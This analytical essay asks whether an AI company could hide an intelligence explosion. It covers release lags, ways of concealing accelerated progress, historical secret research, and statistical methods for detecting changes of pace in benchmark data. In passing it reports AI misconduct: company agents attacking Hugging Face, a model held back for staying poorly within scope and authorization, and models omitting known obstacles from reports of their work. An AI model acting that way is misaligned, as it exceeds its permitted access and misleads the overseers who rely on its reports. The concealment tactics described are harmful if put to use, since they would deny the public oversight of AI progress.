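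The table applies this to an index that used to gain 15 points a year and now gains 30 inside the company. The table starts four months after the doubling, when the faster progress would first have reached the public.

| Time since the lag began to grow | Release lag | Internal lead over the public model | Lead in years of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 10 points | 0.7 |
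| 1 year | 10 months | 25 points | 1.7 |
| 2 years | 16 months | 40 points | 2.7 |
| 3 years | 22 months | 55 points | 3.7 |

The company could hide its progress without selling visibly old models. It could use its better methods to train a small, cheap model that scored no higher than the old trend predicted, and release that as new. Customers would then see ordinary progress at falling prices.

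If progress becomes k times faster, the same calculation gives L′ = 1 − 1/k. The lag must grow by eight months a year to hide a tripling and by about eleven to hide a tenfold acceleration. It never has to grow by more than twelve months a year, because at that rate the public models stop improving. Hiding a tenfold acceleration therefore takes less than twice as much added delay as hiding a doubling. But the internal lead grows by 135 points a year after a tenfold acceleration, compared with 15 after a doubling. The company would be withholding a far more valuable product, and more of its staff would notice something extraordinary.

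How long a company could hide its progress this way depends on its rivals. Suppose a competitor's public model has the same score as the company's and keeps gaining 15 points a year. The secretive company stays level in public and gives up only the extra sales that a stronger model would bring. If the competitor's progress has also doubled and it releases models as promptly as before, the secretive company's public model is 15 points behind after one year and 30 after two. By then, outsiders would have seen the acceleration in the competitor's models. A company could therefore hide a doubling for longest if it alone had sped up, which is also when it would gain the largest lead.

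In November 2026, the Epoch Capabilities Index put GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 almost level, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the thezvi blog. If both companies' rate of progress had doubled and one of them hid it, that company's best public model would trail by almost four points after three months, on the assumed figures. The company could perhaps bear that for a few months by cutting prices. After a year, the gap would equal a full year of progress at the old rate, and many customers would have a reason to switch.

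An intelligence explosion might stay hidden even if nobody tried to hide it. If a company's public releases lag four months behind its internal progress, an explosion that began and ended within four months would be over before outsiders saw any of it.

### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

A release lag can also grow because a company does not trust its own model. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that observers had expected GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI said in late September that it had held the model back. Bloomberg quotes the company as saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

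OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra and had still not released it when, nearly two months later, it launched a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the replacement as its new frontier model for the hardest projects. OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Sol, the lighter model of the earlier generation. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) gives the price of GPT-6.1 Sol and notes that its successor costs the same.

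While a company releases nothing better, its lag grows by a day every day, twice as fast as it would need to grow to hide a doubling in the rate of progress. Outsiders who look only at release dates cannot tell a safety delay from the start of concealment. This hardly matters over two months, because an index that gains 15 points a year gains only 2.5 in that time, but it would become important if one delay followed another.

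OpenAI's internal progress had probably slowed as well. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks. OpenAI's *path to astra* adds that the pause lasted longer for larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, and that the company restarted a large one on 28 August. Later in the autumn it briefly paused training of its most capable systems again, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. During a pause in training, the latest public model gets older while the company's internal lead over it stays about the same. An outsider who assumed that OpenAI had advanced at full speed all autumn would have overestimated that lead.

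A company that wanted to hide an acceleration could give the same explanation as OpenAI, and outsiders could not check it without access to the model. Little suggests that OpenAI was being deceptive. It acknowledged that the model existed, released a successor within two months, and reported several unfavorable results. For example, it said the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

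On the day it launched the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has separate sections on internal deployment and AI self-improvement. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI calls Astra the first model it has deployed externally that meets its "High" threshold for self-improvement, a measure of how far a model can contribute to improving AI systems. That wording doesn't rule out that an unreleased model met the threshold earlier. According to Infobae, before OpenAI widened Astra's use inside the company, it tightened the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. If OpenAI had withheld this model too, outsiders might not have learned that it met the threshold, unless OpenAI had a duty to report internal use.

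### Secret research in cryptography and physics

Researchers have kept important discoveries secret for much longer than a company would need to hide an intelligence explosion. One was public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key that unlocks it. By 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had worked out that such a system was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

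Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman independently published the idea in the United States in 1976. A year later, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. GCHQ had been about six years ahead of public research, but it kept its work secret for 27 years, until 1997.

IBM is a closer comparison to an AI company than GCHQ, which had no customers for the idea and no shareholders to impress. In the early 1970s, IBM engineers designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted and banks around the world used. By 1974 they knew of an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the differences pass through the cipher, which can reveal the key. The engineers strengthened their cipher against this attack,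 but after discussions with the US National Security Agency, IBM kept the method secret because it would have worked against many other ciphers.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack, called differential cryptanalysis, in the late 1980s. They noticed that the Data Encryption Standard resisted it unusually well, and that small changes to the cipher's design made it much weaker. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, confirmed in 1994 that IBM had known of the attack twenty years earlier. Anyone could have examined the published cipher in the meantime, but its design meant little to people who did not know the attack. An AI model built with a secret method could likewise be on sale for years before a rival understood why it was so cheap for its ability.

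Both secrets were ideas that a handful of people could understand and write down in a few pages. An acceleration of AI research would change the daily work of a whole company, so more people would see it. But the company might need to keep it secret for only months. These two cases also cannot show how often secrecy succeeds, because nobody can count the discoveries that are still secret.

Scientists who stop publishing to keep their work secret can reveal that it exists. In 1939 physicists published about a hundred papers on nuclear fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei. In 1940 Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. Early in 1942, while serving in the Soviet air force, he went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to that discovery. He found no response and noticed that the leading American and British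 physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Flyorov concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

He was right. Physicists in the United States had agreed in 1940 to withhold papers on the subject. But from the missing papers he could infer only that a secret programme probably existed, not how large it was or how far it had got. Soviet spies had already obtained British documents on how a bomb might work in 1941, and their reports probably influenced the Soviet decision more than his letter did.

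### Signs that outsiders could watch for

Anyone who tried Flyorov's method on AI companies today would find that they stopped publishing much of their research years ago. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. Ordinary trade secrecy is therefore the most likely explanation for a missing paper. A sudden change would be more informative, for example if everyone at one company who had published on automated research stopped in the same month. Even then, the group might have moved to another employer or to product work.

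Chips and electricity are harder to hide. An observer can estimate a company's total computing capacity from satellite images, power contracts and chip purchases, then subtract what its customers use. If the remainder grows, the company may have put more agents to work on research. But customer use is hard to estimate precisely, so the observer could miss a shift toward research. Suppose a company's data centres draw 1,000 megawatts and the observer thinks customers account for 600, give or take 150. That leaves between 250 and 550 for research and everything else. If the company moved another 100 megawatts from customers to research, the new range would be 350 to 650, which overlaps most of the old one.

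Estimates of customer use are rough because they rely on revenue and prices. GPT-6.2 Astra costs developers 20 per cent less per unit of text than GPT-6 Astra did, so the same revenue now corresponds to 25 per cent more text. OpenAI also claims that the new model needs less text for a given task, and many users pay a flat monthly fee however much they use it. Spare capacity also has common innocent causes, such as a large training run or data centres built ahead of demand.

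The method would also miss an acceleration that came from better software. According to METR, Anthropic's progress doubled without a matching change in hardware. The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

A rise in the price of renting processors might be a sign of hidden progress. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that when algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips, compute prices should rise because each chip can do more valuable work. He saw signs that prices might be rising this way. The most likely explanation other than hidden progress is that ordinary customers want more AI than existing chips can supply. Prices also reflect the whole market, so they would not show which company was responsible.

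Hiring could change in either direction. A company that had automated most of its research might stop recruiting junior programmers, but so might a company that was cutting costs. It might instead recruit more people to review the agents' work, if human review had become the bottleneck, and that would look like normal growth. A company that wanted to avoid attention could move its researchers to other teams.

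Releases that skip a step are easier to check, because outsiders can test both models. If a company releases a model every six months and its index normally gains 15 points a year, each release should gain about 7.5 points. If the pace doubled while the schedule and lag stayed the same, each release would gain 15. Staff would see smooth progress through unreleased models, while the public would see larger jumps. The most common innocent explanation for a larger jump is a longer wait between releases, since a company that releases nothing for a year will also jump 15 points at its old pace. Dividing the gain by the time between releases distinguishes the two cases.

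OpenAI skipped a version when it moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders know why. Mowshowitz found it hard to tell from the few scores on OpenAI's own capability index whether the new model was on the old trend or above it.

Several weak signs together can make a hidden acceleration more plausible, provided that they do not share some other cause. Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 5 per cent and then sees three signs, each twice as likely if the acceleration is real. If the signs are independent, the odds rise from 1:19 to 8:19, a probability of about 30 per cent. But a company with booming sales may buy more chips, publish less and change its hiring. If the sales account for all three signs, together they are little more evidence than one sign alone, and the probability rises only to about 10 per cent.

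Staff testimony is the most direct of these signs, because employees can see how fast progress is and how much of the work AI does. But after so many false alarms, the public might ignore a researcher who announced an intelligence explosion without evidence. Documents such as dated test scores of unreleased models or logs of what the agents did would be much harder to dismiss.

Honest employees can also be wrong about the company's overall pace. According to The Indian Express, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, while METR found that the company's progress had only about doubled. An employee who told a newspaper that work went 12 times faster might be sincerely describing her own tasks, but readers would greatly overestimate how fast the company was advancing.

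## How long a change of pace takes to show in capability data

Outsiders have to estimate a company's overall pace from its models' test scores. A company finishes only a few leading models a year, and every score depends partly on luck, because it varies with which tests the model took and how the testers set it up. A real change of pace can therefore look like chance for months.

### Testing for a change of slope

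On a chart of scores against dates, steady progress appears as a straight line, and the pace is its slope. An analyst who suspects a change can fit one line to all the scores, then fit two lines, one before some date and one after, and compare the fits. The two lines will always fit at least as well because they have more freedom to follow bends in the data, including those that are there by chance. A closer fit to past scores is therefore weak evidence that the pace changed.

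It is fairer to compare the two versions on scores that neither was fitted to. The analyst fits both to the models up to some date and checks how well each predicts the scores of later ones. Suppose an index stands at 150 at the end of June. The single line rises by 15 points a year, while the two-line version has risen by 24 points a year since the previous winter. At the end of December, a new model scores 160. The single line predicted 157.5, which is 2.5 points too low, and the two-line version predicted 162, which is 2 points too high. The two-line version did slightly better, but the difference is too small to choose between them, so the analyst has to repeat the comparison over many dates and models.

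Trying many possible dates for a break makes a false finding more likely. The standard error of a slope is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, and by chance alone an estimate lands two or more standard errors too high about 2.3 per cent of the time. An analyst who tried ten unrelated break dates would have a 21 per cent chance of at least one such result. In a real search, neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the chance is lower than that but still higher than for a single test.

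She can avoid the problem by taking the date from something other than the scores, such as the month when a company gave its researchers a much better coding agent. If she has to search the scores for the date, she can create thousands of artificial series in which the pace never changes, run the same search on each, and count how often it finds a break as large as the one in the real scores.

### How many models an observer needs

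Suppose outsiders see every model as soon as the company finishes it. A new one appears every 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, and scores scatter around true capability with a standard deviation of 2 points. The analyst knows that the old pace was 15 points a year and fits a line only to the models since the change. If there are n models, d years apart, with scatter σ, the standard error of the slope is

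σ / (d × √(n(n² − 1)/12))

For three models the square root is 1.41, so the error is 2 / (0.2 × 1.41), or about 7 points a year. The last two columns of the table show the change in pace divided by this error. Doubling the pace adds 15 points a year to the slope, and a 30 per cent rise adds 4.5.

| Models since the change | Months from first to last | Slope error (points a year) | Doubling, in errors | 30 per cent rise, in errors |
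|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 7.1 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 7 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 12 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 1.9 |

Analysts often treat a change of two standard errors as unlikely to be due to chance. On average, a doubling of the pace reaches that threshold after about five months, and a 30 per cent rise comes close after a year. Because individual estimates scatter around the average, almost half of observers of a real doubling would still find a change of less than two standard errors after five months. After seven months, about nine in ten would find a change of more than two.

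The error falls quickly because each new model adds a score and also lengthens the period that the line covers. For longer series, it is roughly proportional to 1/n^1.5, where n is the number of scores. Halving the size of the change or doubling the scatter therefore makes detection take about 1.6 times as long.

The example assumes that the analyst knows the old slope exactly. If she has to estimate it from six models released in the year before the change, the estimate has an error of 2.4 points. After three new models, the error of the difference between the slopes is √(7.1² + 2.4²), or 7.5, so a doubling of the pace still differs from the old pace by twice the error. A 30 per cent rise is much harder to confirm. It changes the slope by only 4.5 points, which is less than twice the error however many new models appear, because the combined error cannot fall below 2.4. With two years of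 earlier models, the difference reaches twice the error after about 14 months.

The formula also assumes that each model's error is independent of the previous model's. If half of each error carried over to the next model, perhaps because the company kept training for the same kinds of test, the error after a year would be 2.8 points instead of 2.4. A steady drift in the errors would be a bigger problem, because adding more models would not average it out. This would happen if a company put more effort into the tested skills every month, so that its scores rose faster than its models' general ability.

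A one-off jump can also be mistaken for an acceleration. The lines in the table can start at any height. Forcing the new line to start where the old one ended reduces the error with three models from 7.1 points to 4.5. But if capability jumped by 5 points at the change and then continued at its old pace, the forced line would be 15 points a year too steep, making it look as if the pace had doubled.

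The distinction matters for Anthropic's own index, the AECI. METR estimated that the index was rising at 1.9 times its old pace, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). That interval is wider than the one in the idealised table, where a year of models after a doubling gives a range of about 1.7 to 2.3. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous forum user dprkay redrew METR's chart with different selections of models. A jump at the model Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted the points quite well.

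For anyone who sees only released models, the release lag adds to the time in every row. With a lag of four months, a doubling takes about nine months to reach two errors. Testing adds more time. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives one to two weeks as the usual minimum for a single model, and METR skips some releases.

### Discontinuities measured in years of earlier progress

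AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for abrupt progress in the history of technology. To compare jumps in technologies as different as ships and explosives, it measured each one in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if bridges had been getting 5 metres longer each year and a new one beat the trend by 100 metres, the jump counted as a 20-year discontinuity. Where earlier progress looked exponential, AI Impacts extended an exponential curve instead of a straight line.

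*Discontinuous progress in history: an update* (Katja Grace, 2020) reports that AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. They included the first nuclear weapons, measured by energy per unit of weight, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, measured by the time a message took to cross. The survey is a poor guide to how common such jumps are, because the researchers went looking for suspected cases.

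On this scale, if an index gains 15 points a year, a model that scores 15 points above the trend is a one-year discontinuity. AI Impacts focused on jumps of at least ten years, which here would mean 150 points at once. A jump far too small for its survey could still be very important for AI.

The measure also detects acceleration poorly. If the pace doubles in the worked example, each new model gains 6 points instead of 3, which puts it only about ten weeks ahead of where the old trend would have reached starting from the previous model. No single release stands out, yet after three years the company is three years ahead of the old trend. A test for a change in slope can detect this because it combines the small extra gains of many models.

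### Epoch AI's search for an acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI ran such a test on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 per cent time horizon, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. A time horizon that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so any bend in the line is a change of pace.

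Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line. Two allowed for a sudden change. One of these was a line with at most one break, at a date chosen by the software, and the other was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Four bent upwards gradually, from a very slight curve to an exponential. The last was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date.

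To test how well each curve would have forecast progress, Epoch AI fitted it to an early group of models, measured its errors in predicting later ones, then added one more model to the early group and repeated the process. It chose in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. It then checked whether the ranking changed when it dropped single models or short stretches of data.

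For the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started higher and their line rose two to three times as fast, so a one-off jump coincided with an acceleration. Several of the upward curves did almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate or tell whether the pace had risen once and then held steady or was still rising.

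WeirdML V2 was the exception, as a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models taking this benchmark get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not focused their recent training on such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML V2 scores from before reasoning models, too few for a sensitive test.

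The agreement between the other three measures is limited evidence of faster progress overall, because all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes the skills easy to train with reinforcement learning. If companies mainly got better at training checkable skills, all three measures would rise together even if progress elsewhere had not changed.

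Dividing models by type avoids searching for the best break date, but the analysts already knew that reasoning models had done well when they chose the division. Companies also made several changes in the same few months: they made greater use of reinforcement learning, let models use more computing power to answer each question, and trained them to write out their reasoning. Epoch AI warns that its two groups do not separate these changes cleanly. A test of slope can roughly date a change, but separating changes that happened together requires other methods.

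Frequent releases can also look like faster progress in datasets that include only record-setting models, as some of Epoch AI's did. If a company releases four equally capable models instead of one, and scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the four will on average score about 2 points above their true level. Epoch AI's main conclusions stayed the same when it ran its analysis on the numbered main releases of three companies, and on a series that filled in the days between records.

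### False alarms

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested how soon such methods would detect a sudden acceleration. The study came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which also funded it, and the ECI uses its statistical method. The researchers simulated benchmark scores for artificial models whose pace of improvement suddenly rose. Software then chose a break date, fitted a line on each side, and flagged an acceleration if the second slope was a large enough multiple of the first.

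With moderate noise, the software usually detected a doubling within two to three months, about half as long as in the worked example. Detection took longer when only a quarter of the models had accelerated. Noise had the largest effect. When Ho and colleagues raised it from half the baseline to four times the baseline, detection took on average 4.1 times as long. The formula in the worked example gives nearly the same increase, since eight times the scatter requires about four times as many models.

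This speed came with many false alarms. In simulations where the pace never changed, the method reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 per cent depending on the noise and the length of the data. If an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the pace has doubled, an alarm would raise that to only about 40 per cent, even if the method never missed a doubling. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, alongside other evidence.

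The software detected a fourfold increase in pace only slightly sooner than a doubling, although the formula predicts a much bigger difference. False alarms may explain this, since a method that noise easily triggers will also react early to a modest real change.

The researchers then applied the method to real scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The best-fitting break was in April 2024, when the pace at the frontier rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This 1.95-fold acceleration was just short of the twofold threshold they had set for an alarm. The most likely cause was OpenAI's first reasoning model, released that September, several months after the estimated break. With noisy scores and few frontier models, the estimated date can easily be off by that much.

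The same study also fitted a single line to the frontier models, with a slope of 0.55 units a year. A forecaster who extended the trend in September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the following year's models. A near doubling of the pace can therefore be hard to detect from one year of forecasts, even though it matters a great deal if it lasts three years.

### When the measuring instrument changes

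All of these tests require a point on the scale to mean the same thing throughout. METR's time horizon shows how hard this is to guarantee. METR (2026) published new estimates in January based on 228 tasks instead of 170, and the doubling time depended heavily on where the trend began.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
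| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row barely changes because METR kept its old estimates for the models before 2023. The shorter doubling times in the lower rows are consistent with an acceleration, but those rows rely on fewer models. An analyst who picks 2024 as the starting point after seeing the curve steepen there has chosen the break date from the data.

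The differences between the columns are more troubling, because the models were largely the same and only the tasks and testing software had changed. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. Lowering the estimates for older models and raising them for newer ones makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably cover a slightly different range of difficulty and so follow a slightly different trend.

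The human times that define the scale are also uncertain. METR had measured how long people took on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for this uncertainty and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent.

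ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias because the necessary data are not public. METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks. If so, the times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, which would understate the horizons of the strongest models and make growth look slower than it was.

By the spring of 2026 METR was also running out of hard enough tasks. The interval Lee cites for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, covers nearly four doublings, or about eleven months of progress at the pace since 2024. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. After that, a stronger model's score would fall in the unreliable range even if progress had continued at the same pace, so it could hardly show a change of pace.

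Observers can also reach different conclusions because they use different measures. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to the alarm over Mythos Preview's time horizon by pointing out that the model was not far off trend on the broader ECI. He added that METR's tasks were still hard enough to distinguish between models at an 80 per cent success rate. Naam also uses the 80 per cent level when he objects that horizons on real work grow more slowly than METR's chart implies. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal data covers only June to October 2026, which is a short period for estimating a growth rate. However, real work is closer to what the chart is supposed to represent.

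Even when the questions stay the same, a model's score depends on the harness, the software that gives the model its task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Suppose a model scores 60 per cent with one harness and 80 per cent with another that manages its notes better. If testers used the first harness for this model and the second for its successor, the chart would show a jump of 20 points even if the models were identical.

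A comparison over time therefore needs either one harness throughout or tests of the same model on both the old and the new one. METR ran such tests when it changed its testing software in January. It ran five models on the old tasks with both systems, and the estimates differed by up to about a third. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. Across the same tasks, o3 scored significantly higher on the old system, so its fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone. A careless reader could have mistaken Claude Sonnet 4.5's rise for progress, although the model was the same.

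### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November METR published an update with new tests for public models, in which Kinniment and colleagues reported rapid improvement in abilities relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results from a report in *MIT Technology Review*. METR added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

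Exponential growth in a time horizon is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so its continuation does not by itself mean that the pace has changed again. Nor does it contradict METR's finding, two weeks earlier, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. That finding relied partly on unreleased Anthropic models, and on an index instead of a time horizon. If those models are released at the usual intervals, the worked example suggests that outsiders can confirm the new slope only after several more releases.

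The models did much worse at tasks that required judgement. In one, they had to design new evaluations of AI for METR's researchers to grade. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Designing evaluations and judging arguments are closer to directing research than repairing a program is, so these results count against the idea that time horizons on checkable tasks measure progress towards full research automation.

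Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers who had agents write papers on unpublished NeurIPS questions, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. But a test that every model fails is no better at showing a change of pace than one that every model passes. If neither this year's models nor next year's produce an evaluation that METR finds useful, both will score zero, even if the later models come much closer. To measure how fast models are improving at such work, METR would need graders who can give partial credit consistently from year to year, or easier versions of the task that some current models can already do.

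## How AI-driven progress can be credited to other causes

Suppose enough new models have appeared to confirm that a company's progress has sped up. Its researchers used more AI during those months, but the company probably also bought processors, hired people, collected data and changed its training methods. Any of these could have contributed to the speedup. The tests, or the earlier years that analysts chose for comparison, could also make the speedup look larger than it is.

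### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in how large a change they predict, when it should begin and how long it should last.

| Cause | Size of the change | When it begins | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training compute | Depends on how much faster compute grows | With the first model trained on the larger supply | As long as compute keeps growing at the faster rate |
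| More staff | Small, because new staff share the same processors | Some months after hiring speeds up | As long as staff numbers keep growing faster |
| New data | Large in the skills the data cover, small elsewhere | With the first model trained on them | One-off, unless new data keep arriving |
| One new method | Possibly large | At several companies within months, as rivals copy it | Until companies have scaled the method up |
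| Tuning to benchmarks | Large on familiar tests, small on new ones | When the company starts training for the tests | Until testers change the tests |
| Slow earlier period | No more than a return to the older pace | When the slow period ends | Indefinitely |
| Research automation | Grows with AI's share of the work | One model generation after researchers get better tools | Indefinitely, unless other work becomes the bottleneck |

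Compute is the easiest cause to check, because researchers have estimated how much capability it adds. According to figures collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which adds 9 to 10.5 points a year. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third of the previous year's level, which adds another 7 points. The total of 16 to 18 points a year is close to the 15 in the worked examples.

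Compute alone could double the pace from 15 to 30 points a year only if its yearly growth rose from about 4.5-fold to about 45-fold. A company could hardly sustain that growth, and METR was confident that no such increase had happened at Anthropic. But the estimate of 4.5 points comes mostly from older training methods, and companies have published little about how reinforcement learning scales.

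Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. That growth is already part of the old trend, so hiring could explain a faster pace only if hiring itself sped up. Suppose salaries make up a third of research spending, and a company goes from multiplying its staff by 2.5 each year to multiplying it by 5. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, which weights each input by its share of spending, this eventually adds only about 1.5 points a year.

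Outsiders know very little about what companies spend on data, some of which AI now produces. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. An employee of a leading AI company said there that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone. An analyst could correctly list these environments as either new data or research automation.

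A new method can produce a burst of progress that fades as companies scale it up. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, for example, predicts that time horizons will grow more slowly once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. If a company spends 1 per cent of its training budget on reinforcement learning, increasing that amount tenfold raises its total bill by only 9 per cent. Once the share reaches half, another tenfold increase makes the total bill 5.5 times as large.

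The forum commenter Popst makes a similar argument, adding that the ECI's 2024 acceleration came at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help, so those tools cannot have caused it. This is a good objection to crediting AI with the faster trend that began with reasoning models. It is a weaker objection to crediting AI with the later speed-up at Anthropic, because METR's comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, which already included the first year of reasoning models. Still, in a passage that thezvi quotes, METR says that other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025.

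Tuning to benchmarks should leave a gap between test scores and useful work. A study summarised in METR's *Notes* found such a gap in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems taken from real software projects. The maintainers of those projects would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the automatic tests. Tuning could explain an acceleration only if this gap were widening, because a constant gap affects old and new models equally. Testers would need to repeat the comparison for each generation of models to check this.

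The acceleration might also reflect an unusually slow earlier period. Infobae reports that METR concedes growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been abnormally low. An analyst can check this against data from a longer period, or against rivals' models from the same years. If one company had fallen behind, its faster progress should end at about the time it catches up with its rivals.

### Dividing the credit

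Suppose a company's index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 28, and an analyst estimates that faster growth in compute, staff and data explains 3 of the 13 extra points. That leaves 10 points for AI, or 77 per cent of the acceleration. METR's estimate that AI use caused about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration is the same kind of figure.

Without AI, the index would still rise by 18 points a year, rather than 28. AI therefore accounts for 10 points, or 36 per cent of the current pace, and the 77 per cent figure is not its share of the research.

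The analyst calculated AI's 10 points by subtracting the estimated effects of other causes from the total, so any error in those estimates changes AI's figure. If the other causes really account for 7 points, AI's share drops to 46 per cent, and if they account for only 1, it rises to 92 per cent. The effect of any cause the analyst overlooked is also credited to AI.

The baseline matters as much. If the earlier period was unusually slow and the normal pace was 18 points a year, the company has sped up by a factor of 1.6 instead of 1.9. The acceleration is 10 points, and other causes still account for 3 of them, leaving 7 attributed to AI, even though the company's models and present pace are the same in both calculations.

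Subtracting the effects of other causes isolates AI's contribution only if the effects add, but in research they often multiply. Suppose AI tools alone would make a company's progress 1.5 times as fast, and extra processors for experiments would do the same. Together they would make it 2.25 times as fast, a gain of 1.25. Each would have produced a gain of 0.5 alone, and the remaining 0.25 exists only because the company has both the tools to propose more experiments and the processors to run them.

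If a company's AI tools and new processors each multiply its pace of progress by 1.5, together they raise it to 2.25 times the old pace, a gain of 1.25. An analyst who adds the tools first credits them with 0.5 of that gain, or 40 per cent. If she adds the processors first, the tools get 0.75, or 60 per cent. She could split the overlap equally, but no measurement could show that this convention is right. The effect of removing one cause is definite. If the company lost its AI tools and kept the processors, its progress would slow from 2.25 times the old pace to 1.5 times, a loss of one third.

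The causes can also reinforce each other. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more compute, which produces better AI. Todd puts Anthropic's long-run revenue growth at about tenfold a year. Customers of earlier models therefore paid for some of the processors that an analyst lists as a cause other than AI. The contribution of those processors belongs in an estimate of AI's effect on AI progress, but not in an estimate of the effect of automating research.

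### Could uplift explain Claude Mythos Preview?

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and analysts argued over what to credit for the gain. Todd estimated that the new model represented about six months of progress on Anthropic's own index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* put the gain higher and calculated that the model's 50 per cent time horizon should be 87 hours, compared with about 12 for Opus 4.6.

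Todd considered four explanations for the result. It might be a fluke, perhaps because Anthropic was catching up after lagging behind. Anthropic might have trained an unusually large model. The model might have learned general skills of planning and correcting errors that carry over to much longer tasks. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were advancing three times as fast. He found the first two most plausible.

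Anthropic's index showed Mythos Preview well ahead of trend, but external estimates on Epoch AI's scale put it about on trend. One of Todd's readers pointed out that both charts used the same Anthropic data, which the external one converted to include other companies' models. The model was therefore far above Anthropic's own trend but close to the industry's, as one would expect if Anthropic was catching up with other companies.

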